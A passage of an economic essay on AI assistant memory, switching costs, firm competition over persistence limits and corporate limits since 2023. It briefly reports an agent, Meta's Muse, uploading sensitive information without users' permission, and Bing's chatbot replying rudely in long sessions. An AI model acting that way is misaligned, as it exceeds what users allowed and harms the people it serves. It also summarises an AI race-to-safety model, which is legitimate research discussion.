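Users of companion chatbots have a similar complaint. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), they said they valued being remembered because it gave them a sense of shared experience, but the companion sometimes brought up memories at the wrong moment. One companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in a role-play to comfort the user about a fear of thunder. Some participants wanted to inspect, change or delete what the companion had stored.

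In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people who used chatbots for emotional support disagreed about how memory should work. One stressed the importance of keeping every memory. Another wanted to block certain memories for a while and reactivate them later, reasoning that what a person can bear to revisit changes with their emotional state. An automatic expiry date would suit neither of them, because it would delete memories that the first wants to keep and the second wants to be able to recover.

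Small groups of volunteers cannot show how common any of these views is. A representative survey could, but a general question about privacy would not be enough, since people may say they worry about privacy and still accept the default settings. The question would have to include the trade-off, for example whether someone would give up recommendations based on last year's chats to have those chats deleted.

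The evidence on unsupervised agents is mostly anecdotal. NDTV (2026) collected reactions to the launch of Muse, in which some people were excited and others were alarmed at how much data Meta would capture. It also relays a Reuters report that Meta employees testing the agent had seen it upload sensitive information without permission. Global News notes that some companies restrict Muse's access over security concerns. Meta says that purchases and emails need the user's approval, so even a company with an incentive to reduce friction thinks customers want a check on those actions. This evidence doesn't show how many people would let an agent monitor their bills for a year, or whether they would expect it to keep the password afterwards.

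### Who would lose from expiry

A woman with rheumatoid arthritis might have used the same assistant for two years. She has told it that one painkiller leaves her too foggy to work, that she usually has three bad days after a long drive, and that her last flare began with pain in her left wrist. Her clinic has no record of most of this. In February her wrist hurts, and she asks the assistant to help her prepare for an appointment with a new doctor. If the assistant kept information for only 90 days, it could use what she says about her wrist now but none of this history.

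For her, an old fact can matter more than a recent one, because symptoms that return once a year form a pattern only in a record that covers several years. Rebuilding that record takes energy she lacks during a flare. Sumida and colleagues also found signs that people are less satisfied when they have to supply context again.

Asking her to renew the memories is a partial solution. It would work in an ordinary month, but if the request came while she was in hospital, she might not answer it and would lose the record when she was least able to protect it. Renewal could be even harder for people with memory problems. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant for older adults with mild cognitive impairment that reuses summaries of earlier sessions. Many of them would lose those summaries if they had to remember to renew them.

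The health benefit remains unproven. The study of the care assistant lasted three days, did not evaluate clinical outcomes, and recruited people whose everyday thinking was relatively well preserved. An assistant's memory can also be wrong, and a note about a dose that changed last year is dangerous. The woman would be better off with a health file that she keeps deliberately and can correct, while the rest of her chats expire. Setting this up would take her an afternoon, but the product would have to offer the option.

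### What people do when memory is already on

The most useful number would be the share of users who switch memory off, clear it or avoid it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a temporary or incognito mode that neither reads nor writes memory (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*), and the companies can presumably count how often people use it. The figures Zuckerberg gave in October covered accounts, daily use and purchases, but not how many people had cleared Muse's memory or disconnected an app.

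*Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people, gives only a hint of how many users opt out of memory. Six participants had no saved memories in ChatGPT, either because they had disabled the feature or because it had never created any, so that 30% is not an opt-out rate. Five did not know that information could pass from one conversation to another, and eight were unfamiliar with features such as Memory and Temporary Chat. ChatGPT also saves details unprompted, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) documents, so a person can accumulate memories without knowing that the setting exists. One participant said that, now that they knew about it, they would use temporary chats or disable memory for some tasks.

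Opt-out rates would also miss people who dislike memory but leave it on. Willison, who called himself "deeply unhappy" with the feature, was reluctant to turn it off because he wanted to see what ordinary users see. Others may keep it because turning it off would mean losing the useful notes along with the intrusive ones.

Users seem to be behind much of the pressure for continuity. People dislike repeating themselves, and the early use of Muse suggests that many will hand over an errand that takes hours or days. There is much less evidence that they want an assistant to keep everything indefinitely. Apart from the person who wanted every memory preserved, the users described here asked mainly for relevance and control, and sometimes for narrower memory. Memory that covers all past chats, is on by default and has no end date is largely the companies' choice, and their defaults probably account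 for most of the pressure toward it.

A company could test the demand for long memory fairly cheaply. It could give some new subscribers today's default and others a memory that expires after a year unless they choose to keep it, then compare cancellation rates. If most people in the second group turned expiry off as soon as they found the setting, the demand would be real, and any company that imposed a limit could expect complaints.

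## How accumulated memory makes it costly to change assistants

Cancellation rates would be hard to interpret, because some subscribers stay only to avoid losing what an assistant has learned about them. Economists call this loss a switching cost. Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that it arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. For example, someone who has mastered one software package has to learn a competitor's from the beginning.

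### What a customer would have to rebuild

In its first week, a design firm's invoice agent has little more than a list of customers and due dates, so the owner could switch to a rival product in an afternoon. After a year, the owner would have much more to replace.

When a firm switches billing agents, the old agent's notes take the longest to replace. The new agent can copy due dates from the accounting system, but to find out that a customer pays only after the second reminder, it has to send two reminders and wait. If the firm bills quarterly, relearning the habits of forty customers could take most of a year, however good the new model is.

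An owner who switches agents also has to reconnect accounts such as the mailbox and the accounting system. This means signing in again, deciding what the new agent may do in each account, and withdrawing the old agent's access. The time this takes depends mainly on how many accounts are connected, not on how long the owner has used the old agent.

Some of the routines built around an agent exist only in people's heads. The bookkeeper expects a list of late payers on Friday, and the owner knows how much detail to put in a request. The agent may have a written instruction never to chase the local school for payment in August, which is easy to copy to a new assistant, but the bookkeeper's expectations and the owner's knowledge aren't written down.

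Each persistence limit makes switching easier in a different way. Memory expiry leaves the owner with fewer notes to lose. Re-authorization requires the owner to reconnect accounts even to keep the same agent. If access to the mailbox lapses every quarter, connecting it to a rival's agent at that point takes little more effort than reconnecting it to the current one.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving a personal assistant becomes psychologically difficult when its stored history includes intimate disclosures and ways of coping. But AI may reduce the practical work of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will handle the whole migration, so that the only lasting lock-in will come from context that customers cannot export and from other parties who refuse to move. A user could ask a new agent to set up its own connections,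 for example, but it would still lack the notes the old agent had gathered over a year.

### Learning about one user and learning from everyone

Assistants also improve in ways that do not make it harder for users to switch. The economists Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. Google Maps learns across users, so each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions for all drivers. A Nest thermostat learns from a single user, adjusting to the household that owns it.

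An assistant can improve both for all customers and for individual ones. If a company notices from millions of chats that its model misreads tax questions and fixes the problem, every customer benefits, including new ones. Remembering that one customer is vegetarian helps only that customer.

Only within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows with use. Across-user learning can help a leading company stay ahead, since more customers bring more data, which improves the product. But from across-user learning alone, a person who leaves after two years loses only what a new customer would get on the first day.

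Hagiu and Wright model two firms competing for the same customers over an unlimited number of periods. The same conditions decide which firm wins whether the firms learn across users or about each user separately, but the winner earns more when learning is across users. When learning is separate for each user, a customer who thinks ahead knows that each purchase from one firm weakens the other's next offer, and so demands a lower price now.

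Customers who consider only the current period don't demand that discount, and the difference in profit disappears. Many users of assistants probably think this way, and those who don't realize that ChatGPT remembers them can hardly ask for a discount in return.

*Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021), a shorter article on policy, advises regulators to worry less about lock-in from data than about lock-in from ordinary network effects, partly because a challenger can buy data or write better algorithms. That argument is convincing for traffic patterns, but nobody sells a record of how one design firm's customers respond to reminders. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024), a set of lecture slides, says that within-user learning creates "compounding switching costs" and gives the example of a company that has customized ChatGPT Enterprise and wants to move to Claude.

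### What lock-in is worth to the company

The standard result comes from *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the theory. Its simplest model has two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs *c* per period, and switching firms between periods would cost the customer σ.

In the second period the rival is willing to sell at cost, *c*. The customer would lose σ by moving, so the current supplier can charge just under *c* + σ and keep the sale. Both firms know this, so in the first period they compete for the customer who will later bring in that extra σ. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, each firm will accept a loss of up to δσ, and competition drives the first-period price down to *c* − δσ. Farrell and Klemperer leave out discounting, so their prices are *c* − σ in the first period and *c* + σ in the second.

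Suppose an assistant costs $10 a year to provide, δ is 0.9, and each month of use adds $0.50 to σ, the amount the customer would lose by leaving. After twelve months, σ is $6. The first year costs the customer 10 − 0.9 × 6 = $4.60, and the second costs $16. If memory expires after one month, σ never exceeds $0.50, and the two years cost $9.55 and $10.50.

Expiry therefore cuts the company's margin in the second year from $6 to $0.50. The customer still pays a total of $19 in today's money, because a company that expects a smaller margin later offers a smaller discount at the start.

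A company that introduces expiry after signing up its customers loses $5.50 on each one, because it sold the first year at $4.60 expecting to charge $16 afterwards and can now charge only $10.50. A company that shortened an established assistant's memory today would be in roughly the same position if it had been spending money to attract users, hoping to earn more from them later.

Expiry also makes it harder to win back former customers. Someone who leaves to try a rival for a month can return and carry on as before if the company has kept their profile, but has to start again if it has expired.

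The model assumes that neither firm can commit to its future prices, that the customer values the service at more than *c* + σ, and that the two products are otherwise equally good. The last assumption matters a great deal for AI, because if a rival's new model were worth $8 a year more to the customer, memory worth $6 would not be enough to keep them.

In the model, a company can also charge new and old customers different prices, whereas ChatGPT Plus costs the same however long someone has subscribed. Klemperer notes that a company with a single price must compromise between exploiting existing customers and attracting new ones. A company with many locked-in customers tends to set a higher price, so newcomers can undercut it. Free assistants fit the model even less well, since a company can't easily charge less than nothing. It might profit later from advertising, commissions or tighter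 usage limits, and competition may not force it to pass all of that profit on to customers as an early benefit. Klemperer writes that switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, though he calls the empirical evidence thin.

The $0.50 figure is invented, and real switching costs are hard to measure. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal that put the average implicit cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any box. Because a cereal company has no record of its customers' past, habit alone can keep people loyal, so some users would probably stay with an assistant that forgot everything.

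### Is memory an unusually strong form of lock-in?

Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb argues in *The Memory Wars* (2025) that AI memory is the most potent lock-in mechanism yet created. Older software held customers through contracts, integrations and the work of moving data, and a competitor could copy its features. An assistant's memory is specific to its user and, he argues, hard to move. He adds that losing it would interrupt the user's own thinking, and he compares the loss to an amputation. He reports that for his more complex tasks he came to prefer the assistant with which he had the longest history.

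He calls the effect "Network Effect 2.0" and argues that its value grows faster than the amount of memory, because an assistant can combine memories. He compares this to Reed's law, which values a network by the number of groups its members could form. Ten memories can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million.

Most combinations of remembered facts are useless. An assistant gains nothing from combining a user's fondness for dogs, the end date of a lease and a broken camera. Hagiu and Wright assume in their main model that learning eventually stops adding value, which seems more realistic for learning a person's diet or writing style. Sumida and colleagues' diary experiment is consistent with this, since the full record satisfied users hardly more than a summary did. Brcic leaves measuring both the value curve and the switching cost to future work.

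The name is also misleading, because one person's memory does not make the assistant better for anyone else. By Hagiu and Wright's definition, it is a switching cost, not a network effect. Brcic expects a winner-take-all market, but switching costs could equally leave several companies each with its own loyal customers. Hagiu and Wright do find a network effect when a product learns both from each customer's own history and from other customers' data, even if the product is free. A customer who expects their history to tie them to one company will prefer the company that others are likely to choose, because those customers' data will improve its product.

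### What the import tools carry over

Brcic's claim that memory is hard to move has since become easier to test. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The prompt requests a list of everything the assistant has stored or learned about them, including instructions, projects, family details and corrections, with the date of each entry where available. The user pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. To export memories, the user asks Claude to write them out word for word and copies the text.

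The transfer is incomplete. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. A freelance translator's preferred terminology would probably survive, but the fact that she can't take calls while her son is at physiotherapy might not. The old assistant also writes the list of what it remembers and may leave things out, and the company losing the user has little reason to improve that list. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* advises people who had memory switched off in ChatGPT to turn it on and wait a few hours first.

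In *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), which announced Google's import tool in March, a Google product manager acknowledges that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Like Claude, Gemini accepts a pasted summary, but it also accepts complete chat histories. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, then search the old conversations and continue them in Gemini. The tool works only with personal accounts and is not available in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, although EU law gives people a right to data portability.

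Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* calls portability a core reason AI assistants are becoming replaceable components. It says users can move their chat histories to Claude without losing accumulated memory. But Anthropic's instructions describe transferring only a pasted list, not the conversations themselves.

These tools considerably weaken Brcic's argument for an ordinary chat user, whose most useful facts may fit on a few pages. They help the owner of an always-on agent less, because both companies' tools move only text and the owner still has to reconnect accounts and rebuild schedules. It is also unclear who owns a synthesized profile. Hagiu asks whether portability should cover the provider's data as well as the user's, and a profile inferred from a hundred conversations could reasonably count as either.

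### Easier to move, longer to last

If an import tool recovered two-thirds of the value of a year's memory, the switching cost in the earlier example would fall from $6 to $2. The customer would still have all of the memory:

| Arrangement | Switching cost | First-year price | Second-year price | Value of memory to a customer who stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory, no import | $6.00 | $4.60 | $16.00 | $6.00 |
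| Unlimited memory, import recovers two-thirds | $2.00 | $8.20 | $12.00 | $6.00 |
| One-month expiry, no import | $0.50 | $9.55 | $10.50 | $0.50 |

Portability and expiry both reduce the margin a firm later earns on its customers, but only expiry removes the information. A regulator concerned only with competition would have good reason to prefer portability, which lets customers keep what they find useful, although new customers lose part of their introductory discount. Hagiu and Wright find that when firms expect to share data, a challenger may compete less aggressively beforehand, and that customers sometimes end up worse off overall. This happens more often with within-user learning.

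Portability can worsen privacy because exporting a memory creates a copy and leaves the original in place until the user deletes it. Suppose one assistant deletes notes after 90 days and its user exports them on day 80. If the second assistant counts from the date of import, or has no expiry at all, the first company's limit has little effect. The dates in Anthropic's export format could solve this only if the receiving company agreed to apply the original deadline. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training models, so a half-forgotten conversation from 2024 can become new material for a second company. Users can delete imported chats and edit a pasted list before importing it, so a careful person could use the move to clear out old information.

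*Beyond Provenance* (2026) counters with a model in which memory stays valid only if the user and the company keep refreshing it. In that model, policies such as portability widen access now but shrink the stock of memory in the long run. One plausible reason is that a company gains less from keeping a profile accurate when rivals can copy it. But a profile that nobody refreshes may become less reliable and still contain an old diagnosis or a former address.

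Making memories expire could also help new competitors more than many privacy rules do. Hagiu and Wright warn that rules limiting what companies can learn about customers may protect incumbents, which already know enough, while slowing newcomers. If everyone's memories expired after a month, an incumbent with a year of notes would lose all but the last month's, and a newcomer could catch up in four weeks.

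*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes going further than import tools by keeping personal data on the user's device, with cloud models as an optional fallback. It treats current obstacles, such as awkward exports and cost, as engineering problems that developers can solve. Changing assistants would then take very little effort. But no assistant company could make the stored memory expire, because the only complete copy would belong to the user.

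## Whether one company can limit persistence while its rivals do not

A company that shortens its assistant's memory gives up part of the lock-in that memory creates, and some customers may leave for a rival whose assistant remembers everything. But it also spends less on computing and pays for fewer accidents. Whether it can afford to do this alone depends on how these savings compare with the business it loses.

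### A model with two companies

The figures in this model are illustrative. Companies A and B sell equally good assistants and start with the same number of customers. Each customer brings in $10 a month after ordinary costs. If the assistant's persistence is unlimited, the company expects to lose $1 of that to incidents such as data leaks and mistaken purchases, including the resulting refunds and lawsuits. It therefore earns $9 per customer each month.

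A persistence limit, such as a 90-day memory or a mandate that lapses every quarter, saves $1 in computing per customer and halves the incident loss to $0.50. Each customer who stays is then worth $10 + $1 − $0.50 = $10.50. If only one company adopts the limit, 20% of its customers move to the other. If both adopt it, customers gain nothing by switching, but each company loses the 3% who stop using an assistant altogether.

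Monthly profit for each original customer is then:

| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A $10.19, B $10.19 | A $8.40, B $10.80 |
| **A does not limit** | A $10.80, B $8.40 | A $9.00, B $9.00 |

If only one company limits persistence, it keeps 80% of its customers and earns $10.50 from each, or $8.40 per original customer. Its rival's customer base grows by 20%, and at $9 per customer it earns $10.80 per original customer. If both limit persistence, each keeps 97% of its customers and earns about $10.19 per original customer.

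If B limits persistence, A earns $10.19 with a limit and $10.80 without one. If B doesn't, A earns $8.40 with a limit and $9.00 without one. A earns more without a limit in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore go without limits and earn $9.00 each, nearly $1.20 less than if both had set them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma disappears if few enough customers leave. A company that limits alone earns $10.50 × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of customers who leave. This equals $9.00 when *x* is one-seventh, or about 14%. If 13% or fewer would leave, limiting is the better choice whatever the rival does.

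A penalty on unlimited products can have the same effect. Suppose a company must pay *t* dollars a month for each customer with an unlimited assistant. If B is unlimited, A gets 9 − *t* by staying unlimited and 8.40 by limiting, so it prefers the limit once *t* exceeds $0.60. If B limits, A gets 1.2 × (9 − *t*) by staying unlimited and 10.19 by limiting, so a penalty of about $0.51 is enough to make it limit too. A penalty above $0.60 therefore makes limiting the better choice in both cases, and neither company ends up paying it. A company could also limit alone without loss if its remaining customers would pay $0.75 a month extra for an assistant that forgets.

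### The case for pessimism

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

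Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Let *n* be the number of teams, *s* their safety level, *e* their enmity, and μ the importance of capability relative to safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of ε/*n* that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values of μ and *e*, it is 80%.

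If the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds. But when μ is at least *en*, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, every team in the no-information case chooses full safety. Halving the enmity between the two teams in the example is enough to meet this condition.

The market for assistants is less harsh than this race. A company that comes second still has customers, and one company's data leak doesn't destroy its rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues' account of how safety falls still applies. Each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others, then does so again. A company could extend its assistant's memory from 90 days to 180 after a rival's launch, and later remove the limit.

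Competition from a third company can also leave A and B worse off for adopting the limit. If company C does not adopt it and takes 20% of each one's customers, A and B earn $8.40 each, less than if neither had adopted the limit.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, gives a reason to expect the pressure to grow. It compares tools, which give people information to act on, with agents, which act for themselves. When software speeds up one step of a process, the other steps take up a larger share of the total time. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. So as the software improves, a company has more to gain by removing the supervisor.

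This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, since an invoice agent that needs permission for each email spends most of its day waiting. It is much weaker against a mandate that the owner renews each quarter. If the agent asks for renewal a week before the deadline and keeps working in the meantime, the ten minutes the owner spends renewing it don't delay the work. Memory expiry doesn't delay the work either, because it doesn't need to involve a person.

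Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult a long-term memory. An agent can always decline to act, so it should be able to match any tool. By the same reasoning, an assistant with ten years of notes could ignore the old ones and never do worse than one that had deleted them. But Gwern adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when its actions don't help. The sycophancy experiments described earlier suggest that current models often fail to ignore memories that don't help.

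Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, similarly attributes the push toward agents to business sense and user demand. The evidence on users discussed earlier only partly supports the claim about user demand.

### When competitors can hold back

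In 2019 three researchers then at OpenAI examined what would make such restraint possible. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each company expects to gain by defecting. They identify five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a quantity in the model of A and B:

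| Condition | Quantity in the model | A change that would favour limits |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Probability that the rival limits | Proof that the rival keeps to its limit |
| Shared upside | $10.19 when both limit | Customers pay more for assistants with limits |
| Low exposure | $8.40 for limiting alone | Fewer customers leave |
| Low advantage | $10.80 for staying unlimited while the rival limits | A penalty on unlimited assistants |
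| Shared downside | $9.00 when neither limits | Companies pay more of the cost of incidents |

Trust alone doesn't solve the problem, because limiting costs A about $0.60 whether or not B also limits. Trust matters only once A's payoffs from limiting and not limiting are closer together. With a penalty of $0.55, just below the level at which A should limit whatever B does, A should limit if it thinks the chance that B will is above about 53%.

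Askell and colleagues point out that modeling a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies compete repeatedly and can retaliate. Suppose A drops its limit, and B does the same a month later. A gains about $0.61 in the first month, then earns nearly $1.20 a month less than it would have under the joint limit. Dropping the limit makes sense only if A is extremely impatient, valuing a dollar earned next month at less than about a third of a dollar earned now.

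But this threat depends on customers moving back after B drops its limits. If all of A's new customers stay because A's assistant now knows them, A keeps earning 1.2 × 9 = $10.80 a month, and B's retaliation costs A nothing. At least a third of them would have to return for the threat to work. Cooperating to limit memory is therefore difficult, because the customers a defector wins become harder to win back the longer they stay.

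Companies also need to know when a rival has defected. Askell and colleagues warn that without a clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement, companies can't respond to a breach. A competitor can read a company's published 90-day limit but can't see whether the company also deletes the summaries it has made from the old notes. More openness would help, because cooperation depends on knowing what each company does. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, which concerns how capable each team is.

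Many established industries avoid a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason, in pharmaceuticals for example, is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They cite the US nuclear industry's inspection body as a more successful example of self-regulation than the chemical industry's programme, possibly because a government regulator can impose sanctions. Without such pressure, a company leaves costs that fall on others out of its calculations. The $1 incident loss doesn't include the harm to a debtor whose illness is recorded in an invoice agent's notes, unless the debtor can make the company pay.

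Askell and colleagues assume, as a kind of worst case, that companies care only about profit, but say they don't find this assumption plausible. They also note that the first company in a market often has no lasting advantage. Both points suggest that the model of A and B is somewhat too pessimistic.

### Whether a bounded service can compete

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether customers need open-ended agents. He argues that people value an AI system for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job requires every ability. Developers can therefore meet demand with many specialized services and services that create new ones. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. An invoice agent would fit that definition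 if a firm used it to collect the first quarter's debts by 30 June, with no more than $50 of model use.

Such boundaries also have practical benefits. Developers can test components separately and reuse those that work. They can control what a system retains by restarting it from an earlier saved state. Drexler adds that developers who optimize a system for a bounded task tend to remove whatever the task doesn't need.

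A company can also pool the experience of thousands of agents to improve them all, without each agent keeping a lifelong record of its user. Pooling works for lessons that apply across users, but it doesn't replace what an agent learns about one firm's customers.

Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is vital, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. Longer-term decisions leave time for a person to choose, and a system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer that person several excellent options. Whether an agent should keep its access to a mailbox for another three months is one of these slower decisions.

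Drexler also expects people to build open-ended agents unless someone actively prevents it, and he warns that advanced services could harm people while pleasing them. His argument that bounded services can be equally capable is persuasive, but it doesn't show that customers will choose them. A customer who has to set up the same service again every quarter may prefer one that keeps running.

Gwern and Drexler would disagree mainly about the 20% of customers who leave in the model of A and B. If a bounded service does the job equally well, as Drexler expects, fewer should leave. If unlimited agents pull further ahead as models improve, as Gwern expects, more will. Drexler's view seems more plausible for one-off errands such as shopping than for ongoing tasks such as watching bills or keeping a record of symptoms.

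### What investors rewarded

Investors initially gave Meta a strong incentive to make its agent, Muse, as popular as possible. Gulf News reports that Meta's shares rose by more than 20% after Muse launched on 8 September, adding over $200 billion to the company's value. More than half of the percentage gain came on 21 September, when the shares rose 11.3% to close at $741.25, as Scott (2026) reports in *Meta's (NASDAQ: META) Muse AI Agent Adds $192 Billion To Market Cap*.

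Gulf News cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that Muse could earn $10.8 billion a year if it reached a billion users by the end of 2027 and 3% of them paid. Spread over a billion users, the extra $200 billion in Meta's market value comes to $200 each. If that gain were proportional to the number of users, a limit on persistence that drove away a fifth of them would cost shareholders $40 billion. This calculation is crude, but an executive considering a limit would probably make a similar one.

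The rise in Meta's shares is poor evidence about persistence itself. Bank of America's analysts thought early reviewers particularly liked Muse's ability to carry out multi-step tasks with little intervention, which an agent with an end date could also do. Optimism about AI lifted other technology shares at the same time. Meta's shares also rose despite bad news. Dina (2026), in *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*, reports that within 24 hours Amazon had blocked Muse and Meta had patched a flaw in its Mac app.

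Investors' enthusiasm faded when they saw how much Meta was spending. Meta (2026) reported on 21 October that it had invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter, more than the $32.8 billion in cash its operations generated. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) says the shares rose 2.9% in after-hours trading. The next day, a headline carried by finanzen.at's *Meta: 3 Key Takeaways for Long-Term Investors* (2026) said the stock was very weak because the spending had put investors off. Meta had also announced a new class of shares, so the spending may not have been the only reason.

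By 23 November the shares had closed at $597.60 (dpa-AFX, *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK*, 2026), 19% below the September close. If the earlier rise was about 20%, they had started near $618 and had since lost the whole gain. They recovered to $628.96 four days later. *Meta Aktie* (2026), a German stock report, attributes the gap below their peak mainly to worry about AI investment. Two days before that close, they had swung from a 3.7% loss to a 3.4% gain after a report that Meta and Amazon were discussing access for Muse.

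Investors rewarded Meta for a popular agent, then grew anxious about its AI spending. Limiting persistence could make the company's agent less popular but also lower its costs.

### What executives promised

Meta's executives have told investors that they will deal with the cost by making Muse more efficient. On the October call, Mark Zuckerberg said that Muse's computing needs would slow its expansion to other countries, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, says he planned to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and expected large profits within several years. Meta launched Muse in the UK a month after the call.

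More efficient computing would make it harder for one company to keep a limit that its rivals don't have. Suppose the cost of the computing that a limit saves falls from $1 to $0.10 per customer. An unlimited assistant then earns $9.90 a month, while a company that limits alone still earns $8.40. Limiting alone would be more profitable only if fewer than about 6% of customers left. The penalty needed to make limiting the better choice would rise from $0.60 to $1.50, so a penalty that was large enough in 2026 could be too small a year later.

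OpenAI's Fidji Simo made a similar promise in Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year*, a collection of predictions, saying that within a year people will have proactive assistants "constantly running in the background". Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, expects a "constant race" between model makers. Ryan Gavin of Slack predicts that companies will create hundreds of agents per employee and leave most of them idle. If he is right, many business customers would hardly notice their agents expiring, and the share who leave because of a limit could be well below 20%.

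### The inputs nobody has measured

Nobody has published a measurement of any input in the model. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others unchanged, before a company could gain by limiting persistence when its rivals do not.

| Input | Assumed value | Limiting alone pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave for an unlimited rival | 20% | Below about 14% |
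| Computing saved per customer | $1.00 | Above $1.75 |
| Expected incident loss per customer | $1.00 | Above $2.00 |
| Share of that loss the limit prevents | 50% | No value is high enough |
| Earnings per customer before incidents | $10.00 | Below $7.00 |

The 3% of users who stop using assistants when both companies limit persistence affect whether a joint limit is worthwhile, but not this calculation. A joint limit would be worthwhile unless more than about 14% stopped.

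The companies presumably know their own earnings and computing costs. They are less likely to know how much a limit would reduce incident losses, because serious incidents are rare and a company would have to compare similar customers with and without the limit. Liability law could change those losses even if no one measures them precisely. If courts made companies pay twice as much for the harm their agents cause, the expected loss would reach $2, the level at which a company could limit persistence alone and break even.

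The earnings threshold helps explain why OpenAI gave free users a shorter memory than subscribers. When a customer brings in little money, the computing saved by a limit can outweigh the risk of losing that customer. Jefferies' projection for Muse implies monthly revenue of only $0.90 per user, far below $7, yet Meta gives its free users a persistent agent. The model doesn't include what Meta hopes to earn from those users years later.

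The share of customers who leave matters most and may be the easiest to measure. A company could use the trial suggested earlier, in which some new subscribers get a memory that expires. The trial would need to run for well over a year. A three-month trial might record few departures and miss customers who would leave later, once expiry had left them with little stored memory to lose by switching.

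## Limits that companies have set, and how long they lasted

No company has published such a trial, so the closest substitute is the record of limits that companies have placed on their own products and research since 2023. The table groups nine of these limits by what seems to have kept them in place.

| Main support | Limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Microsoft: five turns per Bing chat, February 2023 | Thirty turns by June 2023 |
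| Cost | Anthropic: weekly usage caps, August 2025 | 25% higher from September 2026 |
| Legal threat | Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Announced without an end date |
| Conviction | Anthropic: pledge to pause development if safeguards fall short, 2023 | Removed in February 2026 |
| Conviction, probably | Anthropic: 30-day retention of consumer chats | Five years from 2025 for users who allow training |
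| Unclear | Anthropic: no persistent memory in Claude | Ended in autumn 2025 |
| Reputation and conviction | OpenAI: pause in internal access to a long-horizon model, disclosed July 2026 | Access restored with monitoring |
| Reputation and conviction | OpenAI: pause in training its most capable models, September 2026 | Training resumed without internet access |
| Reputation and conviction | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | Successor released 50 days later |

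### Five turns with Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft was previewing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes went off topic or replied rudely, which brought Microsoft much bad publicity. Microsoft responded by capping chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the old context had to be cleared before the chat could continue.

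Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that the company capped Bing chats because very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. Microsoft expected few people to mind, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But users complained on social media. Within days Microsoft raised the cap and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

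| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

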